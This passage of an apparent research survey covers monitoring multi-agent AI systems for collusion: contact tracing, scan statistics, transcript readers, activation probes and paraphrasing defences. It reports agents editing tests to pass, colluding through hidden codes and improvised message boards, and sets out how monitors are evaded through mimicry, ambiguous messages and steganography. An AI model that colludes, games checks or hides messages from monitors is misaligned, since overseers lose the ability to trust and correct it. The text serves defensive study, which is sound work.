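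That comparison can still mislead, because agents that search a shared store may differ from those that don't. A better test is for the operator to restart the agents from a saved state, remove tmp7, and see whether they still edit their tests. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* points out that a monitor cannot always run such counterfactual simulations, so its definition of collusion does not require proof that communication caused the harm. Still, an operator can often rerun an agent, which no network defender can do with a human user. The operator would have to run the agents several times both with and without tmp7, because their behavior varies from run to run, and simulate any outside service that the agents had changed.

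Some comparisons require fewer reruns. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) rewords a message without changing its meaning, then checks whether the suspected partner reacts more than an uninvolved agent put in its place. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) uses the other agents in the same run as the baseline and looks inside the model for concepts that only one pair shares.

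Arbitrary details can also help, such as the two-letter label on posts to OpenAI's second message board. An operator can ask fresh copies of the model to invent such a label and count how often they choose the same letters. If the copies rarely do, the agents probably got the label from each other or from a common source that the operator can look for.

### Searching for a group of unknown size

In the example the contacts pointed to four agents. Where the contacts are less clear, a monitor can use a scan statistic, which scores every possible group and reports the one that stands out most. It does not need to know the size of the group beforehand. Mohsin and Rahman's monitor applies one to scores from the model's activations, but the arithmetic would work equally well for, say, each agent's number of new contacts. For a group C, the statistic is

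S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the rest) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|)

where |C| and |rest| are the numbers of agents inside and outside the group. The square root corrects for the larger chance variation in the averages of small groups.

Suppose agents 3, 6, 7 and 11 score 2.5, 2.1, 1.8 and 1.6 standard deviations above normal, agent 9 scores 0.5, and the other seven average slightly below zero.

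| Suspected group | S |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 3, 6 | 2.5 |
| 3, 6, 7 | 2.9 |
| 3, 6, 7, 11 | 3.3 |
| 3, 6, 7, 9, 11 | 3.0 |

The statistic picks out the four agents and excludes agent 9. Twelve agents can form 4,094 groups, not counting the empty group and the full set. But the best group of any size consists of the agents with the highest scores, so the software only has to check 11 groups, one per size.

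The value of 3.3 is only mildly surprising because the software chose the best of 4,094 groups. Even if all twelve scores were random noise, the best group's value would be more than 2.5 on average. If an investigator had named these four agents before seeing the scores, a value of 3.3 would have occurred by chance about once in 2,000 times. To account for the software's selection, Mohsin and Rahman based their threshold on the top groups in harmless conversations.

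A monitor can narrow its search to groups of agents linked by a chain of contacts. One family of methods uses past data to measure how unusual each agent's behaviour is, then looks for linked groups with more unusual members than expected. In a linked group of 20, about one agent should be having a day that ranks among its most unusual 5%, so eight would be striking. *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022) reports that earlier methods of this kind corrected poorly for the number of groups they searched, so they missed subtle signals and were imprecise about which agents belonged to the group.

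If the group must be connected, a monitor also can't simply pick the highest-scoring agents, because they may have no contact with each other. *Near-optimal Anomaly Detection in Graphs using Lovász Extended Scan Statistic* (Sharpnack, Krishnamurthy and Singh, 2013) describes the exact test for a well-connected region as computationally infeasible and uses an approximation.

Scan statistics can also follow a graph over time. *Locality statistics for anomaly detection in time series of graphs* (2013) uses them to find parts of a network where communication has become excessive compared with the recent past. The method would probably have detected OpenAI's second board within hours. It would probably also flag a large batch of new tasks that start at once, so operators should compare a burst with their own task schedule before treating it as suspicious.

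### Graph detectors built for agents

Since 2025, researchers have built or adapted several graph detectors for teams of agents. According to *SAIGuard* (2026), G-Safeguard turns the agents' messages into a graph and trains a neural network on labelled examples to find harmful agents, taking into account who communicates with whom. DOMINANT, an older general-purpose method, learns to reconstruct a normal graph and flags the points it reconstructs badly. TAM flags agents whose messages fit poorly with those of their neighbours.

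Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, tested 25 detectors on teams of agents that solved escape-room puzzles. The detectors had to find individual actions that had gone wrong, about 20% of 17,180. The results for some of them were:

| Detector | Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, which uses no graph | Labelled errors | 0.88 |
| G-Safeguard | Labelled errors | 0.83 |
| G-Safeguard | A few labelled errors | 0.80 |
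| DOMINANT | Normal actions only | 0.70 |
| TAM | Normal actions only | 0.42 |

These results are for honest mistakes, and collusion may well be harder to detect. The best detector did not use the graph, and all the good ones learned from labelled errors, but few operators have labelled examples of collusion. TAM's approach looks particularly unsuitable because colluding agents may agree with each other and so closely resemble their neighbours.

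When one error led to others, the detectors were slightly worse at finding the original error than at finding the same kind of error in isolation, with recall up to four percentage points lower. They were generally better at finding errors in the middle of a chain, with recall up to 12 points higher. A monitor may therefore flag an agent partway along a chain first, and an investigator will have to trace the errors back to their origin.

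### Tracing contacts from a confirmed case

Once an operator confirms one case of misconduct, the contact graph shows where to look next. Vaid measured how much this could help in 12 networks of 256 agents. For five rounds, each agent worked on a programming problem with a faulty test and saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated every time and 64 honest ones. On one of the two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12%.

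Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Few detectors of rare misconduct come close to that 44% precision. After confirming that an agent cheated, the operator should review every agent that later read its work, and do the same for each new case. To find where the cheating began, the operator should also check what the confirmed agent had read before it cheated.

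The yield will vary widely. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when Vaid showed it a teammate's accepted cheat. Cheating neighbours alone don't account for the gap between 44% and 2%. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did after seeing an empty record. Experiments that changed only the record give better evidence that contact matters. Adding one accepted cheat raised the share of cheaters from 44% to 96% for one model and from 9% to 86% for another.

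Monitors also need to trace the agents exposed to a blocked attempt. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the code in the shared record, 59 of the 172 agents that saw the code still cheated. Vaid did not test whether deleting the code would reduce cheating.

The effect of exposure also carried over to new work within the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%. Restarting exposed agents without their old conversation might therefore remove much of the effect, at least if the habit has not entered their training.

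Vaid's agents copied what they saw and had no secret plan, so a chain of contacts does not show that anyone conspired. Tracing contacts also requires a log of which agent read what. On a message board every reader is a contact of every writer, so a complete log would reveal most of the group in one step. If agents share a credential, as they did at OpenAI, that step might identify only the shared account.

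## Detecting hidden coordination from messages and model internals

A contact graph shows which agents could have coordinated. To find out whether they did, a monitor has to examine what they exchanged or how they reacted to it. Researchers have built four kinds of detector: language models that read the transcript, statistical tests for dependence between agents' actions, experiments that alter a message and watch the response, and classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Some have near-perfect published scores, but the best-known scores drop sharply when the test includes innocent agents that resemble colluding ones.

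### Language models that read the transcript

The simplest detector is a language model that is given the agents' messages and asked whether the agents are secretly coordinating. The probability it assigns to "yes" can serve as a score. The operator needs no training data and no access to the agents' internals.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* tests such readers in simulated four-player blackjack. In the colluding games, one player tracks which cards have been dealt and uses small talk to tell a partner when the odds are good, so the partner can bet more. Each pair invents its own code. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant the odds were bad. The test used 20 colluding games and 20 honest ones.

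| Reader | Guidance | Colluding games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Look for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | How card counters signal, with examples | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Look for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | How card counters signal | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | How card counters signal, with examples | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion on committees | 11 | 0 |

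The stronger model made no mistakes when given a description of the scheme and some examples. The last row, where it caught 11 of 20, is closer to the situation of an operator who doesn't know what form the coordination will take. Even the perfect score is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 15%, by the 3/n rule from the discussion of base rates, because it includes only 20 honest games.

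Sometimes the transcript contains very little evidence of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman had groups of three to eight agents discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between a fair option and a worse one. In 1,000 of these discussions, some members had private instructions to push the worse option without anyone noticing. In 57% of those attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the worse option before the vote. Two mid-sized language models that read the discussions caught 10% and 25% of the attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

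To test whether reading the messages better would help, Mohsin and Rahman labelled which option every message supported and trained a classifier on each agent's position in each round. It caught only 5% of attempts at the same false-positive rate. They treat this as an upper bound on what anyone could learn from the agents' public positions. Both language models beat it, presumably by picking up on tone or hedging, so the bound does not apply to reading the messages in full. Mohsin and Rahman did not try the largest commercial models, which might do better.

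How much collusion a reader can find in agents' messages depends on how openly the agents discuss it. Shi and colleagues designed a task in which two agents approve each other's work even though a software bug prevents them from checking it properly. Nobody tells them to collude. When the NARCBench team, whose benchmark includes the blackjack games, recreated this task, 229 of 480 rounds involved collusion, but the agents put it into words in only two. Mohsin and Rahman used the episodes that Shi and colleagues had released, in which agents discussed the arrangement openly, and a simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.89. OpenAI's agents also wrote openly on their message boards about what they were doing. Reading transcripts is therefore worth the modest effort, but a transcript that shows no collusion is only weak evidence that none occurred.

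### Tests for dependence between agents

A dependence test checks whether one agent's actions vary with another's more than chance would explain, without considering what their messages mean. It takes a log of actions and usually produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least as strong as the observed one if the agents had acted independently.

In the blackjack games, a monitor with a record of which cards have been dealt can check whether a player's bets follow the odds, without decoding any small talk. The correlation between bets and odds averaged 0.42 for the partner who received the signals and about zero for everyone else. The partner's correlation exceeded 0.5 in 11 of 20 games. But each game lasted only eight hands, so roughly one honest player in ten would exceed 0.5 by chance. The monitor would need to follow the same players over many games, and in most real tasks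 the right hidden quantity to compare their actions with would be unknown.

In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) applied a dependence test to the posts on DSEwiki, a case of real misconduct. The test counts the pairs of edits that different agents made to the same page within 24 hours of each other. It then shuffles the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times, recounting after each shuffle. If the real count is higher than almost all the shuffled counts, different agents edited the same page within 24 hours of each other more often than chance predicts.

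The first attempt gave a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can produce. Murtuza noticed that all 2,286,667 pairs came from different agents. The software had discarded every pair from a single agent before the test began, so the real names gave the highest possible count and shuffling them could only lower it.

A page with four edits, two by agent A and then two by agent B, shows the error. The edits form six pairs, four of which join different agents. If the software keeps only those four, all of them join different agents under the real names, but only two do in two thirds of the shuffles. The real names then look unusual, although nothing about the page suggests coordination. If the software keeps all six pairs, four join different agents in every shuffle, just as under the real names, and the test correctly finds no sign of coordination.

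After the correction, 88.6% of 27,162 pairs came from different agents, significantly less than in the shuffles. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to their own pages. Yet they were certainly coordinating. Murtuza found that 4,320 of 13,692 edits (31.6%) contained the vocabulary agents used to pass on answers, such as "relay" and "cohort". An earlier list of ordinary words, such as "message" and "reply", had matched only 33 edits. The dependence test did not detect this coordination because one agent's long editing session produces many pairs, while a single useful message to another agent produces few. Murtuza adds that the test had limited power with 606 agents of similar activity.

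Shared pages can distort the count in the other direction. Including eight busy pages, among them the wiki's front page, raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and the share from different agents to 95.2%. Almost every visitor edits such pages, so they link unrelated agents, as the style guide did in the example with twelve agents. How well a dependence test works depends on the analyst's idea of what coordination would look like in the log, and here two reasonable-looking choices gave opposite answers.

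### Changing a message and watching the reaction

If two agents share a code, the intended recipient should react to the exact wording of a message, while a stranger in the same position should not. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* turns this idea into a test that an operator can run on saved logs:

1. Take a prompt that the suspected partner received, including the suspicious message, and collect several replies from a fresh copy of the model.
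2. Have a language model reword the message without changing its meaning, and collect replies to the new version.
3. Measure how far the partner's actions shifted.
4. Repeat the first three steps with an outsider, which has the same model and public history but not the partner's private instructions or notes.
5. Subtract the outsider's shift from the partner's.

The third step uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Suppose the partner keeps its price in 90% of replies to the original message and lowers it in 10%, but after the rewording keeps it in 30% and lowers it in 70%. The distance is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2, or 0.6. If the outsider's replies shift by 0.05, the gap is 0.55. Small samples of replies differ a little by chance, so the method also subtracts the distance between two sets of replies to the unchanged message.

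The experiment simulated a market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek v4-flash. In the coded markets, one seller began a message with S to tell a second seller to hold its price, or with L to tell it to lower the price. Each row below covers 40 messages from ten markets.

| Arrangement between the two sellers | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
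| Shared bonus | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Shared bonus, one seller openly states its plan | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Code, with a stated plan that agrees with it | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Code, with a stated plan that contradicts it | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

The test clearly separates the coded markets from the others, but Claude Haiku 5.5 could not do so by reading transcripts. When it saw only the first seller's messages, it found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. When it saw every seller's messages, it flagged only six of the ten markets with the plain code but nine of the ten without collusion, because honest sellers there talked openly about minimum prices.

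These results are averages over ten markets, so they do not give an AUROC or show how often the test would be wrong about a single pair. The experiment also favoured the method, because a script wrote the first seller's messages, the second seller received the code in its instructions, and rewording nearly always changes a first letter. A code that depends on the choice of topic would survive rewording, and the test would miss it. The test also cannot detect sellers that keep prices up only because they share a bonus.

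The later runs of the test needed 7,360 replies to examine 160 messages, or 46 per message. That is far too many for all traffic but practical for a pair of agents that another detector has already flagged. The operator must also be able to rerun the recipient's model with its private prompt, which rules out testing another company's agents.

Agents may also communicate without text. One model can pass its hidden state, a long list of numbers, directly into another model's input. This uses fewer tokens than written messages and is faster, but it leaves nothing for a transcript reader. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, monitor such a channel with a system they call Verifiable Latent Alignments. It records each transfer under an identifier that links it to the recipient's next public action, then makes three checks in order:

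- It measures how far the numbers lie from those in ordinary transfers.
- It compares the recipient's probabilities for each possible action with those in a matched run, ideally one in which the system blocked the transfer.
- It looks for internal features that rarely or never appear in ordinary transfers, using a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

If a transfer does not exceed the threshold on one check, a high score on the next cannot make up for it. The system learns only from ordinary transfers, so it needs no examples of attacks.

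Kaur and colleagues tested it in simulated auctions where some bidders tried to keep bids low. With four small models (Qwen3-0.6B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Phi-4-mini), the mean AUROC was 0.993 when both agents used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. They do not report recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

The guilty cases behind the 0.993 include collusion in plain text as well as through hidden states, so the score does not measure detection of the hidden channel alone. The second check also assumes that a matched run already exists for every case under examination. In a further test with 25 to 100 bidders, where only hidden-state collusion counted as guilty, the second check by itself scored 1.000 in every setting, while the other two scored between 0.5 and 0.667. Detection therefore depended mostly on the matched run, which an operator would have to create for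 each suspicious transfer. The samples were very small, with two guilty and six innocent cases in the smallest setting. The attack was also artificial, because the researchers optimised a fixed signal to produce low bids and told the recipient to expect a private message.

Both intervention tests measure whether a message changed what its recipient did, which the other detectors can only infer. For an operator that can rerun its own agents, the tests seem most useful as a second step, after a detector that needs less compute has raised an alert.

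### Probes on a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, researchers record the activations at the end of each message from agents they know to be colluding or honest. They then use logistic regression to find the direction in the activations that best separates the two groups. A new message's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

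The monitor must then combine the agents' scores into one group score. It might take the highest score, or the average of the top two minus the average of the rest. NARCBench compares five such methods on four open models. The researchers trained the probes on 50 committee scenarios, in which two of four agents had instructions to steer the vote. They then tested the probes, without further training, on the blackjack games and six other kinds of work, such as code review and news reporting. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods.

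| Model | Committees | Other work | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The blackjack results are striking because the probes had not been trained on hidden codes, and the weaker transcript readers found almost nothing in the same games. But no method was best in every setting. The method that compares the agents' activations with each other scored 0.99 on blackjack with GPT-OSS-20B but 0.48 on other work with Qwen3-32B. An operator has to choose a method before knowing what the collusion will look like, so the highest figure in each range overstates the performance to expect.

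At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best method with Llama-3.1-70B caught 38% of colluding runs in tasks other than blackjack, and one method caught every colluding blackjack game. But the tests included only 36 honest runs of the other tasks and 20 honest blackjack games, so a single false alarm would have pushed the rate above 1%. These figures are therefore the recall with no false alarms in a small sample. The true false-positive rate could be as high as 8% for the other tasks and 15% for blackjack.

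The probes did much worse on collusion that nobody had requested. On the recreated version of the task by Shi and colleagues, three of the five methods performed close to chance and the best reached 0.73. The NARCBench team also tried to reproduce OpenAI's message board with GPT-OSS-120B. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution for others to use, too few for a meaningful test.

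### What the probes respond to

In the committee scenarios, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could score perfectly just by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman designed their benchmark to separate receiving the instruction from acting on it. It has 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, played mainly by Qwen3-14B. In some of them, agents receive the same instruction as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they have decided not to collude, and then refuse in the private channel.

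A probe trained with NARCBench's method could not tell these refusers from colluders. Its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The other published detector that Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt scored 0.57 and flagged refusers almost as often as colluders.

One remedy is to include refusers among the innocent examples in training. A probe trained this way separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00 and caught 86% of collusion attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it seems to have relied partly on the instruction and private messages in each agent's context. When Mohsin and Rahman removed these and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. On code reviews and with two larger models, it fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80. Some of the drop may reflect the unfamiliar input, since the probe was not trained on contexts with parts missing. But the probe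 also flagged 59% of groups whose members had the instruction but never acted on it, which suggests that it was responding partly to the instruction itself.

Detection performance also depends on whether scoring happens before or after the vote. After the vote, a rule that flags any group in which someone voted for the worse option has an AUROC of 0.990, because successful collusion means voting for that option. The rule cannot be applied before the vote. The two language models that read the transcripts scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench scores its committee discussions after the vote. NARCBench's own description is inconsistent, since the activations come from the three rounds of discussion in one passage and from the final vote in another.

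Researchers also have to decide which attempts count as collusion. NARCBench kept 36 of its 50 colluding committee runs and dropped those in which the colluders did not both vote as planned or showed no sign of coordinating. This gives clean labels, but a monitor ought to catch failed attempts too, and those leave less evidence. *Colosseum* (2026) similarly distinguishes "collusion-on-paper", in which agents have a motive to collude but their behaviour hardly reflects it, from collusion that takes effect.

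To find out whether activations reveal the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the instruction and told them they could choose whether to follow it. They trained a probe to separate 674 agents that clearly joined from 560 that refused. All of these agents had the same prompt, so the probe could not use the instruction to tell them apart. It separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. When the instruction was removed, it still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73.

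| Training examples | AUROC, colluders against refusers | Same, instruction removed | Recall before the vote at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents | 0.46 | – | 6% |
| The same, plus refusers and other innocent groups | 1.00 | 0.61 | 86% |
| Agents that chose to join or refuse | 0.93 | 0.73 | 19% |

Training the free-choice probe on more kinds of innocent agents raised its recall from 19% to 45%. The earlier example of a million conversations used the 45% figure, and there the probe produced about 1,100 alerts for each true one. Mohsin and Rahman describe the versions with this added training as exploratory, so the 45% may be somewhat too high. The probe's worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed on something in private. Increasing the number of examples of joiners from 160 to 674 raised recall only from 10% to 14%.

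Reading the instruction is still useful when the operator cannot see it, for example if an attacker has slipped it into an agent's input. An agent might also pick up a goal in training, as OpenAI's agents did with their improvised channels. Mohsin and Rahman tested the probes on this second case by training a collusive goal into some agents' weights without mentioning collusion in any prompt. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from similarly trained honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its original threshold it also flagged 21% of the honest groups. The free-choice probe flagged no honest groups but caught only 14% of the colluding ones. The test covered ten scenarios, and the probes may have detected traces of the training text instead of the goal.

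When the researchers erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction did not cause a similar drop. The probes therefore detect something that matters for collusion, which on present evidence is mostly that an agent has a collusive goal and has not rejected it. A positive result may justify a closer look at an agent, but it does not establish that the agent did anything wrong.

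### The same problem in intrusion detection

Intrusion detection has also had misleading test results. In 1998 and 1999, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored the military evaluation that Axelsson relied on. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory generated artificial traffic modelled on an Air Force base and mixed in known attacks. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) objected that the laboratory had not shown that this traffic resembled real traffic or would set off false alarms at a realistic rate. Real networks carry a lot of malformed and puzzling traffic from faulty but innocent software. In a test of collusion monitors, refusers and honest agents with private channels play much the same role as this innocent traffic.

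*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) describes a shortcut in the data. Every internet packet carries a counter that drops by one at each router. In the DARPA recordings, the values 126 and 253 appeared only in attack traffic, while most of the background traffic had 127 or 254. This difference came from how the laboratory set up its simulation, not from how attacks work. A detector could still learn it, just as a probe can learn that an instruction is present.

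A data-mining contest, KDD Cup 99, turned the 1998 recordings into a table of connections that researchers kept using for years. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009) found that about three quarters of its records were duplicates. They trained 21 classifiers, and all 21 correctly classified the same 86% of the test records. With so many easy cases, a high score was weak evidence that a detector was good.

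Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked in *Outside the Closed World* why anomaly detectors based on machine learning had so rarely been deployed, despite a great deal of research. They argued that learning methods are better at recognising things similar to their examples than at finding something new, and that normal traffic varies enormously, even within one network. They also noted that analysts must spend time investigating each false alarm, and that good public data for testing is scarce. Finally, they described a "semantic gap" between detecting that an event is unusual and telling the operator whether it is harmful.

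Most of this carries over to agents. The semantic gap applies especially to activation probes, since a reviewer who sees a high score learns that an agent resembles past colluders but not what it has done. Sommer and Paxson still thought machine learning could be useful for security. They advised researchers to target narrow, well-defined threats and to find out why a detector produces its results before trusting its error rates. Mohsin and Rahman followed the second recommendation by removing the instruction and scoring the messages again.

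The problem persisted after these warnings. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found them widespread. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least in part. The 2026 studies by Yu and colleagues and by Abbasi and colleagues, described earlier, found similar weaknesses in tests of traffic classifiers and agent monitors. A near-perfect score for a new collusion detector therefore warrants some scepticism until its developers have checked whether the detector relies on shortcuts.

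### Controls for a credible test

Mohsin and Rahman propose a set of checks for collusion monitors, and Murtuza offers another for the analysis of agent logs. Together with the weaknesses of the other studies, they suggest the following minimum:

- Score every attempt, including failures, before the outcome is known.
- Include agents that received the instruction and refused it, and honest agents that coordinate in private.
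- Remove the instruction and score the same messages again. Test collusion that nobody requested as well.
- Compare the monitor with trivial rules based on votes, message length or speaking order.
- In a dependence test, choose the pairs without looking at which agents acted, and report whether the result is above or below chance.
- Report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, along with the number of innocent cases. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 innocent cases without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.
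- Set the threshold on one kind of work and measure false alarms on another, preferably the operator's own traffic.
- State what the monitor needs in operation, such as every agent's activations or a matched run for each case.

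## Evasion and the limits of inspecting messages

A monitor can pass all these checks and still fail against agents that know how it works. Security researchers began to study this weakness in IDSs in the late 1990s. They found that attackers could make an IDS misread their traffic or disguise an attack as normal activity. Agents could do both. There is also a mathematical limit on what any monitor can learn by reading messages.

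### When the monitor and the recipient read different things

A network IDS records packets as they pass and has to predict what the receiving machine will do with them. If the prediction is wrong, a good list of known attacks doesn't help. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed that attackers can cause such errors deliberately.

Suppose an IDS raises an alert when a web request contains "phf", the name of a program attackers were known to exploit. The attacker sends the request one letter per packet and adds a packet containing an "x" between the "p" and the "h". Each packet has a counter that drops by one at each router, and the packet expires when the counter reaches zero. The attacker sets the "x" packet's counter so that the packet gets past the IDS but expires before it reaches the server. The IDS reads "pxhf" and raises no alert, while the server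 reads "phf" and runs the program.

An IDS can also make the opposite mistake and discard a packet that the server accepts, and so miss its content. Making the IDS stricter therefore only trades one kind of error for the other. The correct choice depends on the recipient. When two pieces of a packet overlapped and disagreed, for example, Windows NT kept the older data, while several other systems sometimes kept the newer. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial IDSs and found all four vulnerable to every kind of attack they tried.

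An agent's message can mean one thing to the monitor and another to the recipient, even when both receive identical text, because the recipient may have private instructions or notes that the monitor lacks. In the blackjack games described earlier, a complaint about the weather meant bad odds only to the partner. The monitor may also see different text from the recipient, for instance if it examines a shortened copy of each message. An operator can fix this second problem by giving the monitor exactly the text that the recipient's model receives.

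### Rewriting traffic so that one reading remains

In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) proposed a "normaliser", a device that sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites ambiguous packets. In the example, it could raise the counter on the "x" packet so that the packet reaches the server too. The IDS and the server would then both read "pxhf", and the attack would fail. If two packets claim the same position with different contents, the normaliser can forward only the first version. The researchers went through the packet format field by field and found more than 70 such rewrites.

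They considered having the IDS raise an alert on any ambiguous traffic, but the odd, harmless traffic on real networks would trigger false alarms. The IDS could instead follow every possible reading, but the number of readings doubles with each ambiguous letter. Four letters with two versions each give 16 possible words, and twenty give more than a million. Host monitoring removes the ambiguity. It has to be installed everywhere, but that is less of an obstacle for an operator that already controls the software running its agents.

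Normalisation has drawbacks. Raising the counters breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on packets expiring. The normaliser also needs memory to track unfinished connections, and an attacker can try to fill that memory. An overloaded normaliser, unlike a passive IDS, can block traffic it has not examined, but attackers may then be able to cut off legitimate users. Handley and colleagues concede that a normaliser, like Bro, can do little about covert channels when both ends of a connection are compromised.

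The closest equivalent for agents is a strict message format. Ghanem notes that tools leave less room for hidden information if they accept only structured inputs, strip extra spaces and convert everything to a standard form. An agent that reports a test result could fill in "pass" or "fail" and a line number instead of writing a paragraph. This suits routine handoffs, but agents that have to explain a problem or negotiate need free text.

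### Paraphrasing agents' messages

An operator can have a separate language model reword free-text messages before delivering them. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning can remove information carried by the wording, but not information carried by the choice of what to say. According to *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, what survives is at most H(M | X), the uncertainty about the message's meaning M for someone who knows the public context X. If eight meanings are equally likely in that context, the agent's choice among them can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and an accurate paraphrase will deliver all three.

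Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much information hidden in a text's wording remains after paraphrasing. They used several schemes to hide random bits in a language model's answers. In most of the tests, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them before a decoder tried to recover the bits. They counted only what the decoder could reliably learn. For example, if a scheme hides one of 16 possible messages (4 bits) and the decoder is right half the time, only about 1 bit gets through, because the decoder cannot tell which of its guesses are right.

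Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even the best schemes for hiding information to an average of 3 bits per kilobyte of text. One condition is that the paraphraser is too weak to notice the hidden information and preserve it. Roger and Greenblatt also assumed that the operator would train the paraphraser after the writing model was finished, so they did not test schemes that exploit how a particular paraphraser rewrites text. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that, in a test of more recent agents, rewriting the messages in an established channel cut successful communication from 98.8% to 45%, but agents whose messages were rewritten from the start learned to communicate with 75% to 87.5% success.

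Paraphrasing a message more aggressively does more damage to its content. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) compared a light paraphraser with an aggressive one on summaries containing financial and employment details. The aggressive one preserved less of the content and damaged facts that mattered for the decision. Neither can be expected to remove information carried by the meaning. In *Despite Instructions*, one paraphrase changed a statement that logs were available into a statement that they were under active review, which could mislead an honest recipient. Agents also exchange code, file names and numbers, which a paraphraser must leave unchanged.

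Paraphrasing therefore seems most useful for prose between agents that don't need exact wording. The operator should keep the original messages, since the paraphraser may remove evidence that a monitor needs.

### Staying inside the normal profile

An attacker may not need to confuse the monitor if the attack looks normal. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studied this problem with pH, an anomaly detector that monitors a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. The detector learns which short sequences of calls the program normally makes and treats any others as abnormal.

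Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how pH works and can roughly predict its profile of normal behaviour, because a program behaves much the same on similar machines. The attacker then needs a sequence of system calls that does the intended harm and contains only stretches that pH considers normal. Wagner and Soto wrote software to search for such a sequence, starting from a published file-server attack that pH could detect.

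The search found nothing at first, because three of the calls in the attack could not appear in any sequence that pH accepted. Wagner and Soto gave up the original attack's interactive control and settled for adding a secret administrator account, which needed only eight calls. The software surrounded these with 127 calls that had no effect on the attack, and the whole sequence of 135 matched the normal profile. Avoiding detection therefore took about 17 calls in total for each one the attack needed, and it left the attacker with less freedom to act.

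They checked the sequence against the profile but did not run the attack on a protected machine, and they tested only one attack on one program. They recommended that a monitor record the details of each call and whether it succeeded, because much of the padding can consist of calls designed to fail. They also recommended making the profile of normal behaviour as narrow as possible.

Colluding agents are well placed to imitate normal agents, which are often copies of the same model doing similar work. But imitation limits how much they can communicate, because agents that keep to the usual places, times and message lengths have to wait for a suitable occasion and can say less each time. The agents on OpenAI's second message board could not have exchanged so many messages while imitating agents that worked alone. An operator can restrict communication further by defining normal behaviour for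 each task. A profile that lists the two directories a task requires gives agents far fewer ways to communicate unnoticed than one that only records that agents read files.

### How much a message can hide

Suppose that innocent messages follow a probability distribution P and messages with hidden content follow a distribution Q. Cachin measured the difference between them by the relative entropy, or divergence:

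D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

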